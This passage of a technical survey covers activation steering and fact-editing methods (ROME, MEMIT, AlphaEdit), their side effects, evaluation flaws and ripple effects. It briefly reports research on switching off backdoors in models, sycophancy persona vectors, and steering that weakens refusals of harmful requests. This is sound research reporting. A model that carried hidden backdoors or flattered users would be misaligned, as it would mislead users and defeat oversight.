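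On 997 easy school mathematics questions, the steering vector shortened the output by 43% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. None of three random vectors of the same magnitude shortened the output, and the worst made it 19% longer, so the reduction came from the steering vector's direction. Simply asking the model to be concise worked nearly as well, shortening the output by 37% and lowering accuracy by 0.55 points.

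The effect was also stable over long answers. In an earlier test that steered at every paragraph break, there was almost no detectable doubt from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. Vitenko reran 789 steered answers with the steering on and off to see whether the repeated additions built up in the model's stored context. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than a fifth.

Steering reduced accuracy on hard problems, an effect that the easy questions did not reveal. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the loss grew with difficulty, from nothing at level 1 to 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 at level 5. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Hard problems may need the checks that the vector removes, although Vitenko's tests do not separate this from other effects of steering. Halving the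 strength did not clearly restore the lost accuracy.

Comparing a steering vector with random ones can also show that it has no special effect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a certain trigger sets off) in 16 models. A direction that others had successfully used to detect backdoors was no better than random directions at switching them off. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* says that steering often makes models perform worse, and that many studies either don't test for this or use tests that understate it.

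### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the difference-of-means method to character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They called the results *persona vectors*. Researchers can use a persona vector to steer a model, or to measure how strongly an activation expresses the trait by taking the activation's dot product with the vector.

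Developers can use a steering vector to forecast how training will change a trait. Before training, they measure the dataset's example answers and the model's own answers to the same questions along the vector. The larger the difference, the more training on that dataset should shift the trait, and Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that it usually did. The forecast covers only traits that already have a vector. Developers who trained a model on insecure code would have had no warning of its harmful medical advice unless they had thought to measure something like malice.

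The same vector can also be used during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares this with ordinary steering, which subtracts the sycophancy vector while the finished model runs. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning should build less of it into the weights. Unlike ordinary steering, this method changes the weights permanently. The study also fine-tunes a copy without steering to separate the side effects of the vector from those of the training.

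### Side effects on safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models, with 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. They steered for goals such as fewer hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims) and less bias, and then measured everything else. Their score for side effects, which they call *entanglement*, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

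where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. If one score rises from 60% to 70% and another falls from 60% to 50%, the average change is zero but $E$ is 10 points. The squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling, but it also counts an improvement as a side effect.

In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. All five methods still had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or needlessly prolonging a conversation, were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76%.

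Steering against hallucination also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions. The largest shifts were 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model. A developer would struggle to guess that a vector for factual accuracy affects political opinions, and one who had measured the effect in one model might have predicted the wrong direction for the next. Other groups have found that models refused harmful requests less reliably after being steered for something harmless.

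A steering vector that performs well on its target can also have side effects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues used steering vectors to steer models away from social stereotypes. In models that had not been fine-tuned, the vectors suppressed stereotypical outputs. In fine-tuned models, they mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the overall scores did not show this. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses the activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap.

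### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Most of these studies measured a handful of side effects that the researchers had picked. Ong and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 67 behaviours, from giving examples and debugging to showing empathy, and measured how steering each one affected all the others. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each vector, they gave the model 96 prompts from six kinds of conversation, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. They generated four answers per prompt at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. The slope, averaged over the prompts, gives one entry in a *cross-effect matrix*,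 where each row is a steered behaviour and each column is a measured one.

They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The other behaviours stayed in the matrix as columns, since steering a different behaviour might still affect them.

Between 33% and 50% of the entries showed a statistically significant side effect, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The median side effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but a few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

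One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Vectors that score high on it make the model generally more forthcoming. The model takes more initiative, gives more examples, teaches step by step more often, and is less inclined to give minimal answers. Vectors that score low have the opposite effect. A vector's score on this pattern correlates at 0.93 or more with how much it lengthens the answers.

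A developer could therefore probably learn a lot by checking whether a few test answers get longer. This check would not be enough, because about half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern. On the two Gemma models, these included most of the effects on safety behaviours.

Ong and colleagues tested several versions of the objection that many of these are not really side effects, since a model that gives minimal answers will naturally give fewer examples. Length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. Pairs of behaviours that rarely occur together in ordinary text were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. The wording of the judge's instructions barely predicted which behaviours would change together.

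### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

A common way to guess at a steering vector's side effects is to compare its direction with those of other vectors. If the vector for brevity has a high cosine similarity with the vector for rudeness, then steering towards brevity should make the model ruder. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so this method must also predict that steering towards rudeness will make the model briefer to the same degree.

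The measured effects often contradict this. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. Braun and colleagues had found a milder case in their summaries, where steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative but steering the sentiment hardly changed toxicity.

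No symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly for a pair whose two effects have opposite signs. It would still get one of the two right, so even with 26% of pairs opposed, a perfect symmetric measure could predict 87% of the signs correctly. Actual similarity measures did much worse at predicting the size and sign of effects together. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refinements reached 23%.

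Developers sometimes run a similar safety check by comparing a new vector with the direction associated with refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals, so a low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues' forecaster represents the steered behaviour by its vector and the measured behaviour by a probe that estimates the judge's score from an activation. They trained both parts on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

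The first part is a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation where steering acts. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, it goes from layer 16 to layer 20. Multiplying a steering vector by $W$ estimates what the push will look like four layers later. The second part is the set of probes, one for each behaviour, trained at the later layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

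$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the probe for behaviour $j$. A positive number means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one that it should weaken it.

A small invented example shows how this can predict opposite signs. Let the vectors for behaviours A and B be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, let each behaviour's probe be the same as its vector, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

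Steering towards A becomes $(1, 0.5)$ at the later layer, so the forecast for B is +0.5. Steering towards B becomes $(-0.5, 1)$, so the forecast for A is −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0, which suggests that steering towards one has no effect on the other.

Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster in two ways. They left out one steered behaviour and predicted its row of the matrix, or left out one measured behaviour and predicted its column. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between forecasts and measurements, as a range over the three models.

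| Method | What it needs | New steered behaviour | New measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for directions that all vectors share | Steering vectors and ordinary answers | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Probes without $W$ | Ordinary answers | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Full forecaster | Ordinary answers | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
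| Probes applied to really steered activations | Running the steering | 0.33–0.45 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | The measured matrix | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated repeatability of the measurements | A repeat measurement | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The full forecaster beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. It clearly beat the adjusted version in four comparisons and was about level with it in two.

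### How predictable the side effects are

Ong and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their description of side effects as "largely predictable" before steering. When predicting which of two randomly chosen behaviours a vector will raise more, the forecaster is right 58–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement noise can't explain the errors, because repeated measurements correlate at about 0.8 to 0.9.

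The forecasts also cover an easier set of behaviours than the matrix does. Ong and colleagues dropped every measured behaviour whose probe did not work well on ordinary text, which left 37 to 46 of the 67. The selection was fair, since they made it without looking at any side effects. But on all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.30, and for new vectors on Gemma-3-4B the forecaster did worse than predicting each behaviour's average response to the other vectors.

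The forecaster's most impressive result is its accuracy in predicting the signs of effects. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases for the three models, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. But plain cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% on its own largest predictions, according to the appendix, and the difference is too small to rule out chance. The new method's main advantage in predicting signs is therefore that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working vector.

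It predicts the direction of large effects better than it finds them. When an effect it flagged was among the largest tenth, it had the sign right at least 90% of the time, but it flagged only about a fifth of those large effects. A developer who used it to choose five behaviours to check for a new vector would find, on average, between one and two of the most affected. Choosing the behaviours that had responded most to other vectors would find two or three, but this requires measurements from earlier steering.

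Some behaviours, such as initiative, change easily whichever behaviour one steers, while others hardly change. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5–15%. Someone who has steered a model many times will therefore have a fair idea of which behaviours to watch, even with a new vector.

The forecasts lack calibrated sizes, so nobody can compare their error with that of simply guessing that nothing else will change. Most of the forecaster's weakness seems to come from the probes. Replacing the predicted activations with real ones from a steered run barely helped on two of the three models. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes on measured side effects, the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes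 trained on ordinary text can extract, but refitting the probes requires the steering experiments that the forecast was supposed to replace.

A forecast that correctly predicts the judge's scores could still be wrong about what a reader would notice. A second judge model from another company agreed closely with the first on the answers it rescored. However, one of the researchers also rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and only four behaviours, including empathy and the use of analogies, met the standard for agreement with the judge that the researchers had set in advance.

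A coarser forecast, of each vector's total side effects, worked better. The length of $Wv$, the predicted push at the later layer, ranked vectors by this total with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Part of the correlation arose because Ong and colleagues had steered less strongly with the more disruptive vectors. After they adjusted for steering strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant. For the other two models, a developer can use this length to get a reasonable idea of which candidate vector will disturb the model most, but not of which behaviours will change.

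## Editing single facts in the weights

A fact edit has a far narrower aim than a steering vector. The goal might be for a model to place the Space Needle in Paris but answer everything else as before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) for such edits, and many later methods build on it. ROME uses a short formula to change one matrix. We can use the same formula to calculate exactly how the edit will change any other activation at that layer, but not how it will change the model's answers.

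### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP block, treating it as a memory that maps keys to values. The *key* is the vector of all the neuron activations that enter the matrix, and the *value* is the vector that comes out. When the model processes "the Space Needle", the key at the last token of the name should identify the subject, and the value should encode facts about it.

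Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the matrix already handles, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit, the matrix that minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must return the new value $v$ for the subject's key $k$. A Lagrange multiplier $L$, which is a vector here, enforces this condition and adds a term:

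$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + L k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)C = Lk^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ and requiring $W'k = v$ then fixes $L$:

$$L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix returns before the edit. Nobody has a full list of the keys a trained matrix handles, so ROME estimates $C$ from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

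The editor still has to choose $k$ and $v$. For $k$, a program puts each of 50 short random passages before the subject's name and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. There is no formula for $v$, so gradient descent adjusts a vector used in place of the block's output until the new answer becomes probable. A KL penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the subject as a tower.

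Take a small case in which $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. The unedited matrix returns $(1, 0)$ for this key, so the gap is $(-1, 2)$. The denominator is 1, which makes $L$ the same as the gap, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

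The edited matrix returns $(0, 2)$ for $k$, as intended.

### How far an edit leaks

Suppose another subject has the related key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The old matrix returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ for it and the new one returns $(0, 2)$. The difference is $(-0.6, 1.2)$, which is exactly 0.6 of the gap. The perpendicular key $(0, 1)$ gives the same result before and after. In general, a key $x$ receives the share

$$s(x) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} x}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

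of the edit.

The matrix $C$ determines where the leakage goes. Suppose $k = (1, 1)$, and ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The key $(1, 0)$ then receives a tenth of the edit and $(0, 1)$ receives nine tenths. With the identity matrix, each would receive half. ROME therefore shifts leakage toward directions that are rare in Wikipedia text, which should protect ordinary prompts but makes unexpected changes more likely on unusual ones.

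For a known prompt, it takes little compute to calculate how much of the edit each token receives. A developer runs the unedited model up to the edited layer and computes the share from the key at each token. They could do this for a million names before making the edit. But they can't check every prompt users might type, and a name's key also varies with the words before it, which is why ROME averages the subject's key over 50 passages. Even the edited subject may therefore receive more or less than the full edit in a particular sentence.

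The share also measures the change at only one layer. Suppose the old answer about a neighbouring subject leads the new one by 4 logits, and the full edit would shift that difference by 10 logits towards the new answer. If later layers passed the change on in proportion, a share of 0.3 would leave the old answer in place and a share of 0.5 would reverse it. Real layers don't respond proportionally, and attention can carry the altered vector to other tokens.

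With a newer method, too, one can calculate some effects of an edit but has to measure others. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) suppress passages a model has memorised by rewriting the output vectors of a few neurons. They can calculate in advance, from the unembedding matrix alone, what fraction of a requested change in any token's score the edit will achieve. This calculation covers only the neuron's direct contribution to the score. Later computation also affects the final probabilities, so they still tested the side effects by experiment.

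### Many facts at once

ROME's exact constraint works for one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a compromise between new and old facts. Their method, MEMIT, puts all the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and all the gaps in a matrix $R$, and changes the weights by

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. MEMIT therefore weighs the new facts as if the matrix already held 15,000 typical keys. In the small example above, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT makes only half the change, and the key $(1, 0)$ returns $(0.5, 1)$ instead of $(0, 2)$.

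MEMIT also spreads an edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the activation that layer 8 should output, then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference. After recomputing the activations, it changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each step alters the keys that the next layer receives, so no single share describes the whole edit, and calculating the leakage for another prompt requires running that prompt through every edited layer.

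Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent leakage onto known facts altogether. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, they multiply the update by a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. The protected outputs then stay as they were:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In practice, $K_0$ comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Their keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled facts, and it covers other facts only if their keys resemble those in the sample.

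The small example shows what protection can cost. Suppose the editor protects the related key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and still insists that $(1, 0)$ return $(0, 2)$. The only update that satisfies both conditions gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The related key now returns $(0.6, 0.8)$, as it did originally, but the key $(0, 1)$, which plain ROME did not change, receives −0.75 times the edit. An MLP has thousands of directions instead of two, so there will usually be a less harmful direction for the edit. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so it would make only part of this change. Still, the projection does not protect the keys it leaves out, and it can make the results for some of them worse.

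### What the standard tests count

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. One example is that the physicist Pierre Curie's field was medicine. For this edit, the success and paraphrase scores require only that the edited model give "medicine" a higher probability than "physics". The locality test uses neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true, instead of random questions. It checks that the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one for these subjects.

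On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for success and 96.4% for paraphrases. Its score for neighbours was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model, so the damage was small. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the new statement alone also reached 100% success, but its score for neighbours fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Testing neighbours detects this kind of damage much better than testing random questions. On zsRE, an older benchmark that checks one unrelated fact per edit, every method scored between 23% and 25% on these facts, whether or not it damaged neighbours.

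These tests compare only two answers, so a model can pass while giving a third answer a higher probability than either. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, also counted how often the correct answer was the model's top choice. After 1,000 ROME edits, GPT-2 XL passed the two-answer locality test for 92% of neighbours, but the correct answer was its top choice for none of them. The model had collapsed, and it gave both answers such low probabilities that comparing them meant little. A developer who looked only at the 92% would have thought the edits had unusually little effect on neighbouring facts.

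A code model can pass a test after a failed edit by avoiding the function that was edited. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, edited three code models to use altered versions of Python functions. For example, they renamed `tuple` to `create_tuple`. They then ran the models' programs in a version of Python with these changes. With GRACE, a method that keeps edits in a separate memory, CodeLlama solved 41% of problems within five attempts, 13% by using the altered function and 28% by working around it. On a small extra set of problems that required the altered function, no method scored above 20% on any model.

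Their results also show that a single edit can do a lot of harm. After one MEMIT edit, DeepSeek-Coder solved only 28% of the unrelated problems it had solved before. This is probably because the target of each edit was a whole program, whereas targets in CounterFact are only a word or two. If so, good locality scores for short facts are weak evidence that edits with longer content will leave unrelated behavior intact.

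### Whole answers

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well edits work when someone simply asks the edited model a question. They built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one edit at a time. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the edited model answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work.

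Scores fell mainly because the tests were more realistic, not because the questions were new. The same methods scored 95.6% on the new benchmark with the usual tests. With realistic tests, their scores also fell on the older benchmarks, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE.

Much of the gap comes from *teacher forcing*. In the usual test, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have started with "Carlos", the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives credit if the model then predicts "Coppola". The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Both steps require already having the correct answer.

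Hakimi and colleagues found the same problem with memorised text. Of 6,831 passages that seemed memorised under teacher forcing, a model could reproduce only 634 when continuing from its own output.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions under different conditions. The table arranges their results so that each row includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE, like GRACE, stores edits in added parts of the model.

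| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

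Letting generation run until the model stopped on its own hurt ROME's results most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, so a fact edit can cause the kind of loop that other edits try to fix. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

Whether this counts as failure depends on how the reply is used. The first three words give the right answer, which is enough for a person who stops there but not for a program that stores the whole reply. An unedited model may also keep writing after its answer, so the edits may not have caused the whole drop. The order of the rows matters too. Without instructions before the question, letting the model's output run until it ended on its own cut fine-tuning's score from 100% to 20.2%.

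The table shows that the usual test is not a reliable way to rank the methods. GRACE comes second in the first row and last in all the others. A developer who chose a method by its published success rate could easily have picked the worst one.

### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

The ROME formula does not specify which layer to edit, so Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to look for it. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt about a subject, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embedding, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value. If the correct answer returned, they inferred that this activation carried the fact.

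Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks contributed much more at this position than attention did. Based on these results, Meng and colleagues edited middle-layer MLPs at the end of the name, and the edits worked.

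In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work because they change the place where the model stores the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. ROME still achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at its default layer, 6, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

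Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need some care because ROME succeeded nearly every time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and locality scores, with fine-tuning, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. In these variants, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they edited the model to answer correctly despite a noisy subject in the prompt, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment and has little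 practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. An edit to a different layer can override what those layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Tracing shows where the information travels during a run, but an edit may be most effective somewhere else.

This conflicts less with the ROME paper than it may seem. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. Tracing also correctly identified the last token of the name as the best position to edit. Hase and colleagues refuted only the idea that tracing can show which layer to edit for a particular fact, at least in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

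Later researchers still describe the approach as "locate, then edit", but they often use a default layer instead of locating one. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips tracing and uses the layer that a standard software package selects. That choice is reasonable on this evidence, because a layer's record on other facts predicts an edit's success much better than an analysis of the fact itself. Similarly, earlier steering experiments predicted a new vector's side effects better than the vector's direction did.

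### Repeated edits

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe how a model edited this way first slowly forgets earlier edits and other facts, then suddenly breaks down. When they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time, the score for neighbours declined throughout. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT.

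The scores depend heavily on how many edits there are, whether they arrive together, and which test the researchers use.

| Study | Model | Method | Edits | Success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | ROME | 10,000, one at a time | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000, in one batch | 98.9% | 73.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 2,000, in sequence | 65.7% | 51.6% |
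| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 2,000, in sequence | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 1,000, one at a time | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | FT-M | 1,000, one at a time | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GRACE | 1,000, one at a time | 2.2% | 100.0% |

The first four rows compare the probabilities of two answers, so ROME's 50.2% is about chance. Its performance had started to deteriorate at only 32 edits. The last three rows use whole answers. Across all six methods and three models, Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of 9.3% after 1,000 edits, or about 3% without FT-M. They used a corrected version of ROME because the original software computed its keys inconsistently, but this version still got at most one answer in a thousand right.

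A common explanation for the collapse is that the edited matrix grows. The *norm* of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If 1,000 edits each have a norm of 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 32. If they all point in the same direction, the norm is 1,000. As the matrix grows, the edited block adds larger vectors to the residual stream. Because the model rescales the stream before each later block, the other blocks' contributions count for less. Fang and colleagues describe a related symptom in Llama 3, whose activations drifted from their original distribution as the edits accumulated.

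MEMIT's success also depends on how the edits are batched. In a single batch, it balances all the new facts against the old ones at once. When edits are made one at a time, it computes each for a matrix that earlier edits have already altered. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best with all its edits in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches became smaller. When they made 100 edits in five batches of 20, each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and the later batches were also less successful. Even a single batch of 1,000 edits had a success rate below 30%, compared with 98.9% for 10,000 edits on GPT-J. Their stricter test probably explains much of that difference, though the models differ too.

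Chhetri and colleagues saw the most complete collapse when they applied their changes to Python functions one after another. After edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or MALMEN, none of the three code models solved any problems, whether or not they involved a changed function. Some of the output was just "def" repeated endlessly. After constrained fine-tuning, the models still solved 26–42% of problems that needed a changed function and 33–40% of the rest. GRACE did best, with 52–58% of the first group and 81–95% of the second.

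GRACE does little damage because it leaves the original weights unchanged. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, it also had almost no effect when the question was worded differently from the edit. A-GRACE, a variant meant to help with this, preserved the model's behavior on 95% of unrelated problems for CodeQwen but on none for the other two code models, so the CodeQwen result would not have predicted the others.

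AlphaEdit delays the collapse longest of the weight-editing methods in the table. It protects the sampled Wikipedia facts and, in a sequence of edits, adds a penalty for disturbing earlier ones. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 still wrote fluently and had most of the new facts, but its score for neighbours on the lenient test had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%. Because of the penalty, every new fact also leaves a little less room for the next, so the method can delay the problem but probably not remove it.

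On GPT-J, the advantage was much smaller to begin with, because MEMIT also reached 98.6% success after 2,000 edits in Fang and colleagues' tests, compared with only 65.7% on Llama 3. A developer could not have predicted from either method's formula that Llama 3, the newer model, would be so much easier to break.

An alternative to editing the weights is to put the new facts in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InComeS*, compared the two approaches on questions that combine several facts. For single edits to Qwen2.5-7B, prompting scored 73.7% and AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, scored 53.7%. With 100 edits at once, both scored about 50%.

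Baghel and colleagues tried to fix failed edits by running the same method again on the edited model. For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, four rounds of MEMIT raised the share of edits whose new answer was the model's top prediction from 79.0% to 99.7%, while the share of correct answers about neighbours fell from 75.0% to 68.7%. On Llama 2, one extra round lowered the share of edits whose new answer was the top prediction from 91.7% to 14.3%. The model's *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, rose from 42 to about 9,400.

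## Ripple effects of fact edits

Suppose someone edits a language model so that it names Syria, not the United States, as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to study *ripple effects*, the changes that editing one fact causes in others. The currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship should become the Syrian pound, but his mother's identity and Kate Winslet's citizenship should stay the same. Qin and colleagues also expect the model to say that DiCaprio mainly speaks Arabic. That is more doubtful, because people can change citizenship without changing language, and it raises the belief-revision problem again.

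Fact edits can change a model's answers in ways that don't follow from the new fact. After edits to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language.

### Six tests around one fact

The usual tests of fact edits cover few ripple effects. Paraphrase prompts only restate the edited fact, and CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria. In its running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

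| Criterion | What it covers | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's sibling | Becomes Prince |
| Compositionality I | The new fact, then a fact about the new answer | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | A fact that leads to the subject, then the new fact | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
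| Subject aliasing | The new fact under another name | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson | Still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | Stays the same |

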